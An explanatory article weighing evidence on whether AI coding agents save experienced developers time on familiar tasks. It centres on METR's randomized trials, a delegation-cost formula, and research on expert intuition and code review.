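# Do AI coding agents outperform experienced developers on tasks the developer already knows how to approach?

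## What is being compared, and what counts as strong intuition

An AI coding agent is a program, built on a large language model, that reads and edits files, runs commands and tests, and works through a programming task in many steps with little human input. These agents spread among professional programmers during 2025, and by late 2026 their makers were selling agents for jobs that last days. An agent is obviously useful when a developer would otherwise have to read up on an unfamiliar library or search through someone else's code, but its benefit is less obvious when the developer sees at once how to do the task.

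In the spring of 2025, Domenic Denicola worked through 19 tasks on jsdom for a study by METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do. jsdom is a project of just over a million lines of code that imitates most of a web browser. Denicola has worked on it since 2012 and is now its only active maintainer (the developer who decides which changes enter a project). A simulated coin toss decided whether he could use AI on each task. He had to do one bug fix without AI, which he had guessed would take 20 minutes, and it took him 6.

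Whether an agent would have outperformed him depends on what we compare and what we count. Suppose he had spent three minutes describing the bug, the agent had produced a correct fix in four, and he had then spent five minutes checking it. The agent's four minutes are fewer than the six he took, but he would have spent eight minutes of his own time, and the whole job would have taken twelve. If he had answered email while the agent worked, he might still feel that he came out ahead.

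### Some vocabulary

A repository stores a project's files and a history of every saved change, or commit. An issue is an entry describing something that needs doing, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature. A developer responds with a pull request, a proposed change submitted for review. Another developer, often a maintainer, reads and tests the change, may ask for corrections, and then merges it into the project. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), the paper on the trial that Denicola joined, gives an example from pandas, a popular Python package. One issue described correlations far above 1, which are impossible. The pull request limited results to between −1 and 1, and the reviewer asked whether other functions needed the same repair, so a change that works may still need more work before it is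 merged.

Agents differ from autocomplete, though the same editor often offers both. Traditional autocomplete finishes a name that the code already contains. AI autocomplete, given the first line of a function for adding two numbers, proposes the line that returns their sum, and the developer accepts or rejects it. *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (Agarwal, He and Vasilescu, 2026) lists four differences: agents work without continuous guidance, change many files, break a requirement into smaller steps, and mostly deliver pull requests instead of inline suggestions. Developers in the METR trial mostly worked in Cursor, an editor that has both an agent and autocomplete. They used the agent on 55% of the tasks where they were free to use AI, and autocomplete on the vast majority, so the trial's result about "AI tools" is only partly a result about agents.

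### Two comparisons

In an agent-alone comparison, researchers compare an agent's unaided work on a task with a human's work on the same task. They usually use a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring method. In a typical task, reproduced in OpenAI's *Introducing Codex* (2025), the agent gets a copy of the repository for astropy, a Python package for astronomy, and a user's report that one function gives wrong answers for nested models. The agent has to fix the code by editing and testing it, and only a full solution counts. If researchers also know how long people take on such tasks, they can calculate the agent's time horizon, which is the task length, measured in human completion time, at which the agent succeeds at a given rate, usually 50%.

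A with-and-without comparison sets developers who may use AI against developers who may not, or has the same developers do some tasks each way. A randomised trial assigns tasks to the two conditions by chance. Nobody can do the same task twice with a fresh mind, so researchers average over many tasks and rely on chance to spread the hard ones about evenly. One can learn very little from a single task. For example, one of Denicola's tasks with AI took more than four hours against an estimate of 30 minutes, and one without AI took 90 minutes against an estimate of 60.

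An average from a limited number of tasks is uncertain, and a confidence interval measures that uncertainty. Becker and colleagues found that tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI, with a 95% interval from 2% to 39% longer. If researchers repeated such a trial many times and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true average. In a later trial by METR (2026), ten of the same developers took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. That interval includes zero, so the estimate alone does not rule out that AI made no difference.

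Studies of agents working alone don't show how developers perform with AI, or the reverse. Becker and colleagues had evidence of both kinds, and the results differed. They found preliminary evidence that agents running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from Anthropic, could often build the core functionality described in an issue, in several of the same repositories where developers took longer when they used AI. But the agents typically omitted key tests and important documentation, and broke style rules. Someone has to find and fix these problems, and an agent-alone score does not include that person's time.

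The inference also fails in the other direction, because an agent that cannot finish a task may still save a developer time on part of it. One participant discovered a helper function in his own project through Cursor. A slowdown among developers using AI does not show that an agent alone would have taken longer than they did, since their time includes writing prompts, waiting, and reviewing output that they then threw away. Denicola points out that developers in the trial worked with AI on one task at a time. He thought it would probably be better to write detailed descriptions of all nine of his AI-allowed tasks and run nine agents at once, a workflow the trial did not measure.

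### What to count

The with-and-without trials mostly report a change in completion time:

change = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time with AI disallowed) − 1

A value of −50% means tasks took half as long with AI, and +100% means they took twice as long. Some authors reverse the signs (Denicola gives the trial's interval as −40% to −2%, counting a slowdown as negative), so it is worth checking which convention a source uses. A percentage change in time also differs from the corresponding change in speed. If tasks take 19% longer, a developer completes about 16% fewer per hour.

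"Time" can mean time on the clock or the developer's own working time. METR's 2025 trial measured working time. If a pull request waited three days for a reviewer and then needed 20 minutes of changes, the developer recorded 20 minutes. The distinction hardly mattered during coding with the tools of early 2025, because developers spent only about 4% of their time waiting for AI output. It matters a good deal for agents that work in the background. By the second trial, some developers told METR they struggled to report their hours because they worked on something unrelated until the agent finished. With such an agent, a familiar task may well take longer on the clock but less of the developer's working time.

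Success rate is the natural measure for an agent working alone, but it is hard for an agent to beat a developer on familiar tasks by this measure, because a developer who already knows the fix will nearly always succeed. An agent that succeeds on four in five such tasks has a lower success rate, however fast it runs. Whether it is still worth using depends on how quickly the developer can spot its failures.

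Quality is harder to define. Some participants in METR's second trial said that their code differed between the two conditions, in style or in how much documentation and testing they wrote. For them, comparing completion times means comparing the time taken to produce different code. Agarwal and colleagues measure output and quality separately. For each project, they track commits and lines added as output, and code complexity and warnings from automatic checkers as quality. Complexity rose even in projects where agents brought no lasting gain in output.

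Finally, price matters less than one might expect on small jobs. *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, an article on Anthropic's Opus 5 model, gives average costs of $1.54 to $2.75 per task for three leading models of mid-2026, based on a mixed set of economically useful tasks rather than bug fixes specifically. METR paid its first group of developers $150 an hour, so $2.75 would buy 66 seconds of their time. On a six-minute bug, the agent's fee matters much less than whether checking its work takes one minute or five. Long runs with many agents can cost much more, because the bill grows with the amount of text the models read and write.

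### Three meanings of "experienced"

Studies differ in whether they call participants experienced because of their years of programming, their knowledge of one codebase, or their knowledge of one type of task.

Years of experience are the easiest measure to collect and probably the least informative. In *Correlates of Programmer Efficacy and Their Link to Experience* (2023), years of programming had a correlation of only 0.15 with how effectively participants worked, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Participants' ratings of themselves against their peers had a correlation of 0.59. Baltes and Diehl, in *Towards a Theory of Software Development Expertise* (2018), concluded that years may or may not be a fair stand-in for expertise, depending on the background of the people in the sample. One reason they may not be is that someone with twenty years of experience can still be new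 to a particular task. Developers surveyed for *A Family of Experiments on Test-Driven Development* (2020) reported less experience with the language they were about to use than with programming in general, and even less with unit testing (writing small automatic checks for pieces of code).

Knowledge of a codebase is more specific. Becker and colleagues measured it by time and activity on the project, and their developers averaged five years and 1,500 commits on the repositories studied. Much of what such developers know is tacit and not written down. One of them described a line of code that had to stay because of an unusual backwards-compatibility case, which the model had no information about. Commit counts are a rough proxy for this knowledge, since even regular contributors seldom work on some parts of a million-line project.

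A developer can know a project well without knowing the type of task at hand. One such developer in the METR trial had never worked with Git hooks, scripts that run automatically when someone saves a change, and he estimated that the task would have taken him three more hours without AI. *Synthesizing Research on Programmers' Mental Models of Programs, Tasks and Concepts* (2022) found 63 studies that took participants' experience into account, but only ten of them looked at experience of the specific task. The METR trial measured this kind of experience for about half of its tasks. Before the coin toss, developers rated their prior exposure to that type of task from 1 to 5, and also how much reference material they would need, with "entirely from memory and experience" at one end of the scale.

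Strong intuition is best taken to mean that the developer knows how to approach a task before starting it. Such a task is called familiar here. The approach can come from knowledge of the code (she knows which file the bug is in) or of the type of task (she knows what the fix looks like). Years in the profession provide neither kind of knowledge. Even a maintainer's knowledge of his own code is sometimes not enough. Denicola's four-hour overrun happened while he was investigating why single tests sometimes took more than 70 seconds, and an investigation is more or less by definition a task whose answer the developer doesn't have yet. Familiar tasks can also be long. Denicola also had to write a large number of similar tests, which is highly predictable work, and it took 4 hours 20 minutes with AI allowed.

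People may flatter themselves in self-ratings, so *Using Hypotheses as a Debugging Aid* (2020) instead used nine multiple-choice questions about the technologies involved. But the questions avoided anything directly related to the bugs in the study, so as not to give participants a head start, and therefore could not measure whether someone already knew how to fix those bugs. A self-rating made before the work is at least meant to measure this. There is also some reason to trust developers' judgement of their own tasks, since in the METR trial their forecasts of how long tasks would take without AI had a correlation of 0.59 with the actual times. Still, a self-rating cannot distinguish a developer whose intuition is sound from one who is confident but wrong.

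### The tools, by date

A result about coding agents is a result about the agents of a particular month. The tools changed as follows.

- February to April 2025: developers used chat websites, autocomplete and editors such as Cursor, whose agent mode became the default on 19 February. Five days later came a limited preview of Claude Code, which Anthropic's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code* presented as a command-line tool that searches code, edits files, runs tests and commits changes, with the developer following each step.
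- May 2025: OpenAI released Codex, an agent that works on its own copy of a repository in the cloud, usually for 1 to 30 minutes per task, with many tasks in parallel. OpenAI admitted that delegating to it took longer than editing interactively. Claude Code went on general release the same month.
- November and December 2025: Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, removed his code editor after Anthropic's Opus 4.5 model appeared, having noticed that he no longer used it, as Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. In December SiliconANGLE (2025) described OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Codex as especially good at time-consuming work such as refactoring, which means improving existing code without adding features.
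- February 2026: Claude Code gained teams of agents, in which a lead agent hands out work to others that run in parallel, as Osmani (2026) explains in *Claude Code Swarms*.
- June 2026: Anthropic made Claude Fable 5 generally available on 9 June, the date that Ashley (2026) gives in *Claude Fable 5 Is Most Consequential Where Software Is Built*. According to Anthropic, its lead over the company's other models grew with the length and complexity of the task, which leaves open how much it added on a six-minute bug.
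- September 2026: OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra brought an experimental feature to Codex that lets the agent keep notes and search its earlier work during long tasks, InfoQ (2026) reported, so that it can recover requirements and test results from hours before.
- November 2026: Claude Fable 5.2 followed. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* describes it as able to run loosely specified engineering work for days and to coordinate hundreds of subordinate agents, sometimes more than a thousand.

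## When handing over a familiar task saves time

### Intuition as recognition

Psychologists explain intuition, in the sense of an answer that arrives before any deliberate reasoning, as recognition. Kahneman and Klein (2009), in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, adopt Herbert Simon's definition, in which a cue in the situation gives the expert access to information in memory, and that information provides the answer. Kahneman had spent much of his career on experiments in which intuitive judgement went wrong, while Klein had studied experts at work, including the commanders of fire crews. The commanders usually thought of only one option, imagined how it would play out, and went ahead if they saw no problem with it. Klein and his colleagues had expected them to weigh up two.

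Programmers seem to have a similar stock of patterns. Soloway and Ehrlich (1984), in *Empirical Studies of Programming Knowledge*, proposed that experts know "programming plans", which are generic fragments of code for common operations, along with conventions for how to put programs together. Their two studies supported this. One such fragment is a loop that keeps a running total, which an experienced programmer doesn't work out afresh each time. A maintainer presumably also knows patterns specific to one project, such as which function usually causes a certain kind of failure.

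Kahneman and Klein think an intuition can be trusted when the setting is regular enough for its cues to be informative and the person has had the chance to learn those cues, which takes practice and good feedback. They would trust a nurse's sense that an infant is ill more than a trader's sense of where a stock is going. Some parts of programming meet these conditions rather well. Developers can see a test fail within seconds, and the same sorts of bugs turn up in the same files for years. Feedback on a design decision is much slower, and the developer may have left the project by the time it arrives. So the same person's intuition probably deserves more trust on a bug fix than on a redesign. Kahneman and Klein call this unevenness "fractionated expertise" and think it is the norm among professionals.

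Experts can't always say what they know. Kahneman and Klein describe nurses in neonatal intensive care who could detect life-threatening infections before the blood tests came back but at first could not explain how. Researchers had to question them about particular cases to find out which signs they were using. The same problem can make delegation harder, because an agent needs instructions and a developer may know how to fix something before she can describe the fix. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 users of coding agents in August and September 2026, and one of them complained of spending "more time explaining the codebase and correcting assumptions".

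### When the first idea is wrong

A wrong intuition feels the same as a right one. Kahneman and Klein stress that people cannot tell by introspection where an intuition came from, and that high confidence is a poor sign of accuracy.

*Using Hypotheses as a Debugging Aid* gives some idea of how often developers' first guesses about a bug are wrong. Twenty participants, from a graduate course that included many full-time developers, looked for defects in three small programs that were new to them. They proposed a median of two hypotheses per defect. Overall, 39% of the hypotheses were correct, but only 11% were correct when participants had seen the program run but not its code. Participants who had the right hypothesis before they could edit or run the code were about five times as likely to fix the defect. A maintainer should guess far better in her own project, but a wrong guess would still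 waste her time by leading her to read code unrelated to the bug.

Experts may be more prone to the subtler mistake of settling for a familiar approach that works and missing a better one. In *The Mechanisms and Boundary Conditions of the Einstellung Effect in Chess*, Sheridan and Reingold (2013) tracked players' eyes on problems that contained both a familiar move and a better one elsewhere on the board. When the familiar move was good but not the best, the players who chose it, experts included, kept looking at it throughout. When the familiar move was a blunder, every expert avoided it. If programming is similar, a developer's intuition on a familiar task will seldom be disastrous, but an agent without her habits might sometimes find a simpler solution.

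That benefit is less likely if she passes her approach on to the agent. *XYEval* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) added a confident but wrong suggestion to each of a set of tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real issues from open-source projects. A language model that had seen the correct fix wrote the suggestions, which pointed to the wrong file, change or cause. The success rate of Claude Opus 4.8 fell from 90.0% to 75.5%, and that of GPT 5.5 from 80.5% to 64.0%. Bad advice does not always hurt, since Gemini 3.7 Flash did slightly better with it than without it on a harder benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. The suggestions were also deliberately misleading, and a developer's honest mistakes may be easier for an agent to spot. Even so, a developer who is sure of the wrong answer can't rely on an agent to correct her. Working by hand wouldn't protect her either, since she would then pursue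 the wrong idea herself.

### The delegation inequality

Suppose now that the developer's approach is sound. She could do the task directly in H minutes. If she hands it over, she spends s minutes instructing the agent, w minutes waiting with nothing else to do, and r minutes reviewing the result. The result is usable with probability p. If it is not, she throws it away and does the task by hand. Her expected time with the agent is then

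s + w + r + (1 − p)H

She pays the first three costs every time and the last only when the agent fails. Since the alternative is H, delegation saves time only if

s + w + r < pH

and the expected saving is pH − (s + w + r).

*GDPval*, a study by OpenAI researchers (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), used nearly the same formula to compare models with experts on work from 44 occupations. It left out s because the instructions already existed, and it counted a model's output as usable only if a grader preferred it to the expert's own. On average, experts needed 404 minutes to do a task and 109 minutes to review a model's attempt. GPT-5 produced its output about 90 times faster than the experts, but graders preferred its work only 39% of the time. After including the time to review outputs and redo rejected work, experts would have been only 1.12 times faster with GPT-5 than without it.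 With the older GPT-4o, which won 12.5% of comparisons, they would have lost time.

Those models date from 2024 and 2025, and p has risen since. *Management as AI superpower*, a One Useful Thing newsletter article that describes the same trade-off in words, reports that GPT-5.2 matched or beat the experts 72% of the time, and estimates that using it saves three hours on a seven-hour task. It adds that a long task leaves far more room for checking than a short one. If a task takes an hour by hand and half an hour to check, it is worth handing over only when the agent is very likely to succeed.

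The figures in the table are illustrative, not measurements. All times are in minutes.

| Case | H | s | w | r | p | Expected time with agent | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar task | 120 | 5 | 5 | 15 | 0.6 | 73 | 47 |
| Familiar task | 40 | 5 | 5 | 15 | 0.6 | 41 | −1 |
| Familiar task, more reliable agent | 40 | 5 | 5 | 15 | 0.9 | 29 | 11 |
| Familiar task, quicker to instruct and review | 40 | 3 | 5 | 8 | 0.6 | 32 | 8 |

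The agent does equally well in the first two rows, and the developer's overhead is 25 minutes in both. The only difference is that the unfamiliar task would have taken her two hours on her own and the familiar one 40 minutes, which turns a saving of 47 minutes into a loss of one minute. At p = 0.6, the agent could save her at most 24 minutes on the familiar task, even if instructing, waiting and reviewing took no time. On a six-minute bug, the limit would be under four minutes.

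A lower H does not by itself mean a higher p. Patwardhan and colleagues found that models won most often on tasks that took under two hours and less often as tasks got longer, but those times were for experts in general. If a task is quick only because a developer has done it many times before, it is no easier for the agent unless she tells it what she knows.

The fourth row shows the case where she does know more and this helps. She can name the file and describe the fix in three minutes, and she needs eight to recognise a correct result. Handing over the task then saves her eight minutes, although the agent is no more reliable than before. Clearer instructions might also raise p. One Useful Thing argues that expertise helps at every stage, since an expert gives better instructions, notices errors sooner, and is better at correcting them.

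Some developers seem to expect familiar work to need less supervision. Ververs, Dadkhah and Prechelt (2026), in *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent*, asked users of coding agents how they would want to work on two tasks, on a scale from 1 (a clean hand-off) to 5 (continuous collaboration). The average was 2.64 for a familiar kind of change in code they knew well, and 4.04 for subtle work in code they did not know. About a third still preferred to collaborate on the familiar change. But the question also described that change as easy to check, which many familiar tasks are not. Respondents also had to assume they were using an agent, so their answers can't show whether they would have been quicker without one.

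There is also evidence that people who know a project review more thoroughly. *Are We All Using Agents the Same Way?* (2026) examined 6,819 accepted agent-produced pull requests and found that core developers engaged more deeply in review and suggested alternative solutions, while peripheral developers tended to merge changes even when verification was incomplete. The study covers depth of review rather than time spent, but it would still be unsafe to assume that r always falls with familiarity. A developer who knows how the code should look may also reject work that a newcomer would accept, which lowers p.

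Familiarity can therefore increase or reduce the time saved by handing over a task, and the theory doesn't establish which effect is larger. In this model, the change in completion time is (s + w + r)/H − p, which gives −39% for the unfamiliar task and −20% for the familiar one in the fourth row. For the familiar task to match the 39% reduction, its overhead would have to fall from 25 minutes to a little over eight. Waiting alone takes five minutes, and the developer's knowledge can't shorten that, except perhaps by saving the agent a search.

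Near the break-even point, small differences determine whether delegating saves time. If the developer in the second row reviewed two minutes faster, her one-minute loss would become a one-minute gain. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026) prove more generally, in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, that arbitrarily small differences in the ability to verify can lead to sharply different behaviour. In their model, workers choose both whether to delegate and how hard to check. Two equally experienced developers could therefore both be right when one delegates a familiar task and the other does it by hand. In the survey by Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 59% said they worked without an agent when doing the task themselves would be faster or easier, and 38% said they did so when guiding and correcting the agent would take more effort than the task. Such tasks evidently exist, though the survey does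 not show how common they are.

### What the formula leaves out

The formula treats tasks one at a time. If the developer can do other useful work while the agent runs, w drops to zero, and the familiar task in the second row saves four minutes instead of losing one. Running several agents at once makes this easier to arrange, but in the same survey, 58% found it very or extremely demanding to track changes across files, sessions or agents. Some developers now have agents do part of the supervision. One developer quoted in *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026) reviews only changes that have "already been checked for obvious mistakes". That shortens r, although someone has to set up and maintain the reviewing agents.

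The assumption that she throws away every failed attempt is often too pessimistic. If she could finish a failed attempt in 20 minutes instead of starting again, the familiar task in the second row would take 33 minutes on average, saving seven minutes. When Patwardhan and colleagues had graders re-examine GPT-5's losing work, the most common verdict was "acceptable but subpar". In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) recalculated the GDPval result, assuming that a repair could take anywhere from no time to as long as a full redo. GPT-5's speedup could then lie anywhere between 1.12 and 3.56 times. Even 3.56 times is far below 90 times, because the expert still has to review everything.

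A single probability of "usable" also doesn't capture differences in quality. Two results can both pass review even if one is harder to maintain. In the survey by Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 65% of respondents had noticed code becoming more complex, bloated or hard to maintain over time, and 51% kept some work for themselves because they wanted to understand the problem deeply or practise a skill. That understanding or practice may make the next task faster, but it doesn't count towards the time saved on this one.

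Finally, reviewers miss errors. Lijo models review as a search in which the chance of finding an error within V minutes, if there is one, is 1 − e^(−V/κ), where κ is the average time needed to find it. If κ is five minutes, a value Lijo uses as an example, 15 minutes of review catches 95% of errors and eight minutes catches 80%. A developer who knows the code well enough to find errors in under three minutes on average can stop after eight and still catch 95%. Another developer may still need five minutes on average but stop after eight because she feels sure of herself. If four in ten of the agent's results are bad, she lets through about eight bad results per hundred tasks, instead of the two she would miss with 15 minutes of review. Her recorded time on a 40-minute task falls by about nine minutes, partly because she spends less time reviewing and partly because she finds fewer errors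 that would make her start again. The shorter review saves time overall only if each missed error takes less than about two and a half hours to fix later.

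## The 2025 trial with developers on their own projects

The delegation formula leaves open how long developers spend instructing, waiting and reviewing, and how often they can use the AI's output. METR's first trial offers some evidence on both. Screen recordings showed how developers divided their time, and Cursor usage data showed how often they accepted its output. The trial's main result, though, is the total time that developers who knew their code very well spent on real work, with and without AI.

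### How the trial worked

Becker and colleagues recruited active contributors to large open-source projects. Fifty-one developers filled in a first survey, and 16 were in the final data. Their projects included scikit-learn, a popular machine-learning library, and GHC, a Haskell compiler. The average project was about ten years old, and developers had worked on theirs for five years on average, more than half of its life.

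Each developer listed bugs, features and other jobs that they wanted to do anyway, and broke up anything longer than about two hours where possible. They forecast how long each job would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then determined whether they could use AI for that job. This order matters because a developer who already knew the result of the flip might have picked jobs that suited it, or split one job into three and appeared more productive.

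One task was to fix a bug in stdlib, a JavaScript library. A function for splitting text into sentences returned the second and third exclamation marks of "HAPPY BIRTHDAY!!!" as separate sentences. The developer expected the fix to take an hour without AI or 45 minutes with it. The coin flip assigned the task to the no-AI condition, and the developer finished it in 24 minutes.

On tasks where AI was allowed, developers could use any AI tool or none. They most often used Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet or 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best models available in early 2025. On the other tasks they could not use generative AI, including AI autocomplete, but could still use search engines. METR trained everyone to use Cursor's agent on their own code, asked them to record their screens and paid them $150 an hour. Hourly pay gives people little reason to hurry, but paying a bonus for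 each finished task instead could have tempted them to lower their standards.

The developers submitted their changes for review as usual and reported how long they had worked before and after the review. They finished 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 without, averaging two hours each. The trial did not compare agents working alone with developers.

### From 34% to 19%

Tasks took 34% longer on average when developers could use AI. That raw figure is too high, because the coin flips happened to put slightly harder tasks in the AI group. Developers had forecast that those tasks would take 116 minutes on average without AI, against 106 minutes for the rest. A difference of that size could easily arise by chance, but it still distorts a simple comparison of averages. Becker and colleagues therefore fitted this equation:

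log T = α + β·AI + δ·log F + ε

T is the time a task took. AI is 1 if the developer could use AI and 0 otherwise. F is the developer's forecast of the time without AI, δ measures how closely actual times follow the forecasts, and ε covers everything else that affected the time. β is the effect of allowing AI when the forecast is the same. The proportional change in completion time is e^β − 1, so a β of 0.174 means tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed.

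Since developers made their forecasts before the coin flip, adjusting for them mostly removes noise and does not favour either condition. Taking logarithms also reduces the influence of extreme cases, such as a half-hour job that takes four hours, which would dominate an average in minutes. Dividing the raw ratio of 1.34 by the ratio of the forecasts (116/106) gives about 1.22, so differences in task difficulty probably account for most of the drop from 34% to 19%, and the logarithms for much of the rest.

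The 95% interval is wide, from 2% to 39% longer. It widened somewhat more when the researchers allowed for the possibility that other developers might have taken part, which matters because the lower end is so close to zero. An estimated three quarters of the developers took longer with AI, and the rest took less time.

The estimate measures the effect of allowing developers to use AI, whether or not they used it. In a sample of 44 recorded tasks where AI was allowed, developers didn't prompt a model in about one in six. If permission made no difference to those tasks, the slowdown on the others would be closer to 23%.

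A 2026 reanalysis, *Modelling variation in the METR uplift study*, estimates what the average effect would be across many similar trials with different developers and conditions. A single trial can't show how much such results would vary, so the reanalysis uses typical amounts of variation from collections of medical and economic trials. It estimates a 66% to 79% probability that AI slowed developers down in general, depending on the assumptions. That makes a general slowdown much less certain than the original interval suggests, although medical trials may be a poor guide to how much the effects of coding tools vary.

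### What people believed

| Source of the estimate | Change in completion time with AI |
|---|---|
| 34 economics experts, forecasting the result | −39% |
| 54 machine-learning experts, forecasting the result | −38% |
| The developers, before the tasks | −24% |
| The developers, after the trial | −20% |
| Measured | +19% |

The experts had read a detailed description of the trial and could earn $50 or $100 for an accurate forecast. Becker and colleagues report in their summary that none of the machine-learning experts expected tasks to take longer with AI. The developers' mistake is more surprising, because they had just spent many hours working both with and without AI.

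METR (2025) considered this gap between belief and measurement a more robust finding than the slowdown, and thought about making it the headline result. It judged the gap more robust because the confidence interval only just excludes zero effect, while a 20% time saving is far outside it. METR also expected the gap to carry over to more settings than the 19% slowdown would.

Slower work may have felt faster with AI because it was more engaging or took less effort. Denicola said he could treat repetitive jobs as a game in which the agent did as much as possible and he did as little as possible. This made them more engaging, but he did not think it made them quicker. Other developers said that working with AI took less effort. After the trial, 69% of participants kept using Cursor, so they presumably got something out of it, though not necessarily faster work.

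Another participant, Quentin Anthony, pointed to sunk costs in an interview for DX's *Unpacking METR findings*. Someone who has spent half an hour failing to get a usable outline from a model has to choose between trying for another half hour and admitting that the first was wasted. Anthony advises setting a time limit, such as ten minutes for a single function. The delegation formula covers only one attempt, but in practice a developer may instruct the model and review its output several times.

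The developers were better at judging which tasks suited AI than at judging how much it would help. The slowdown shrank steadily as the saving they forecast grew, and Becker and colleagues found no slowdown on tasks where the developers had forecast a saving of a third or more. So a developer who thinks AI will help more with one task than with another may well be right, even if she overestimates how much it will help with both.

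### Where the time went

Labellers watched 143 hours of screen recordings, about 29% of all hours worked, and noted what the developer was doing roughly every ten seconds. The researchers discarded faulty recordings, recordings that did not match the reported times, and tasks on which developers had broken the rules, which left 74 tasks to analyse.

When developers could use AI, they spent a smaller share of their time writing code and reading or searching for information. They instead wrote prompts, reviewed and cleaned up AI output (about 9% of their time) and waited for it (4%). They were also idle for a somewhat larger share of the time. One developer mentioned going on Twitter while the AI worked, though another never waited more than about 20 seconds.

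Reviewing and waiting cannot explain the whole slowdown. Suppose a task takes 100 minutes without AI and 119 with it. Reviewing and waiting would take 13% of the 119 minutes, or about 15 minutes, so the task would still take nearly 104 minutes without them. Developers must therefore have spent at least as much extra time on prompting, idling and other work as they saved on coding and searching. A model that answered instantly would have removed only the 4% of time spent waiting.

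These shares are approximate because the labellers started with the shorter recordings and many developers did not record small changes they made after review. The shares may be different for longer tasks.

### Slower on familiar tasks

The developers' ratings of prior task exposure show whether AI had a different effect on familiar types of task. On the form that they filled in, which Becker and colleagues reproduce, the five ratings meant:

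- 1: never done this type of task
- 2: seen it done, but never done it
- 3: attempted it once
- 4: done it multiple times
- 5: expert at it

The researchers counted 4 and 5 as high exposure and the rest as low because this split the tasks roughly in half. They therefore compared types of task the developer had done repeatedly with types the developer had attempted at most once.

Becker and colleagues report that AI slowed developers down more on the high-exposure tasks and on tasks that needed little reference material. They call this moderate evidence, and participants' comments fit it. One developer who did not know how to write a certain test for a web interface got a working answer from Cursor on the third request and found it "super helpful". Another, the dedicated maintainer of a very specialised part of the code, said "there is no way agent mode can do better than me".

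To estimate the effect for each group, the researchers extended their equation:

log T = α + β₁·AI + β₂·X + β₃·(AI × X) + δ·log F + ε

X is 1 for high-exposure tasks and 0 for low-exposure tasks. The change in completion time is e^β₁ − 1 for low-exposure tasks and e^(β₁ + β₃) − 1 for high-exposure tasks, so it differs with familiarity only if β₃ is not 0.

The trial was too small to estimate β₃ well. The researchers began collecting the ratings only halfway through, which leaves about 120 tasks, or some 30 for each combination of high or low exposure with AI or without it. For the full trial, the standard error of β (roughly, how far off the estimate is likely to be) is about 0.08. Each exposure group has about a quarter of the tasks, so the standard error would be about 0.16 for each group and 0.23 for the difference between them. β₃ would have to be around 0.44 to be clearly distinguishable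 from chance. That could mean that AI made no difference to unfamiliar tasks but made familiar ones take more than 50% longer. By this rough calculation, the trial could have confirmed only a very large difference. Becker and colleagues also warn against relying on any single comparison between subsets.

Another problem, which more tasks would not solve, is that the trial randomized whether a developer could use AI on a task but not how familiar the task was. Some developers may have rated most of their tasks 5 and others hardly any, in which case the comparison is partly between people and projects. Familiar tasks may also have been shorter. The equation accounts for tasks with shorter forecasts taking less time, but not for AI possibly affecting them differently. If ten minutes of prompting and reviewing add 25% to a 40-minute task but only 8% to a two-hour one, an effect of task length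 could look like an effect of familiarity.

The result on reference material has a further problem, because the paper's text reverses the rating scale. On the developers' form, 3 meant they could do the task entirely from memory and 1 meant they needed extensive documentation, but the text describes 1 and 2 as low needs and 3 as high needs. Reinhart (2025), in *Effect of AI on programming productivity*, a guide to the trial's public dataset, also lists 1 as needing no resources and 3 as needing many.

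If only the description is wrong, AI did slow developers down more when they could work from memory, as reported. If the analysis also used the reversed labels, the slowdown was greater when they had to look things up. One could check this in the public data, because people who call themselves experts at a type of task should need less documentation for it. The two ratings should therefore tend to rise together if 3 really means "from memory". Until someone settles this, the exposure rating is the better evidence because its direction is clear.

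Even the low-exposure tasks were in code the developers had worked on for years. The trial therefore can't show how much AI would have helped someone new to the project, or how much of the overall slowdown came from the developers' familiarity with the code rather than with the type of task.

### Why AI did not help more

Becker and colleagues considered 21 possible reasons for the slowdown. They judged that five probably contributed, including the developers' familiarity with their projects, and that six probably did not. They could not decide about the other ten.

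Excessive optimism is another factor, and it helps explain how a slowdown was possible. The developers didn't have to use AI, but they expected it to save time and believed afterwards that it had. Developers who cared only about speed would have stopped using AI if they had noticed it was slowing them down.

A third factor is that the AI was unreliable. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of the outputs Cursor generated. Three quarters of them said they read every line of AI-generated code they used, and 56% said they often had to make major changes to it. If a single output had covered a whole task, then by the delegation inequality, AI would have saved time only if prompting, waiting and reviewing together took less than 44% of the time needed to do the task by hand. Real tasks usually took several outputs, so this comparison is rough. In one example of the formula's worst case, a developer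 spent at least an hour trying to solve an issue with AI, then threw away all the changes and did the work himself.

The size of the projects probably contributed to the slowdown. One developer thought a refactoring task had been too big for the AI, which "introduced as many errors as it fixed". The last of the five factors is tacit knowledge. Developers compared the AI to a new contributor, and one complained that it did not pick the right place to make edits. The evidence on size and tacit knowledge is mostly remarks like these, plus earlier trials that found time savings on smaller and newer projects. No comparison within the trial isolates either factor.

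Denicola's tasks show how several of these causes can combine. He used Cursor's agent to write large numbers of tests for jsdom, and the tests kept breaking the project's conventions. The agent left out the link to each test's issue, repeated the test's name in two places, and made up new cases instead of reproducing the bug a user had reported. He improved his prompt until he got three or four good tests in a row. Then the output would go wrong again, often in bizarre ways, and he had to restart the session and paste the prompt back in.

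Tacit knowledge does not fully explain these failures, since the neighbouring folders contained plenty of tests that followed the conventions, and the agent could have copied them. Later agents with better models may well make better use of the files they have, but they will still have to infer or ask for any reason that nobody wrote down.

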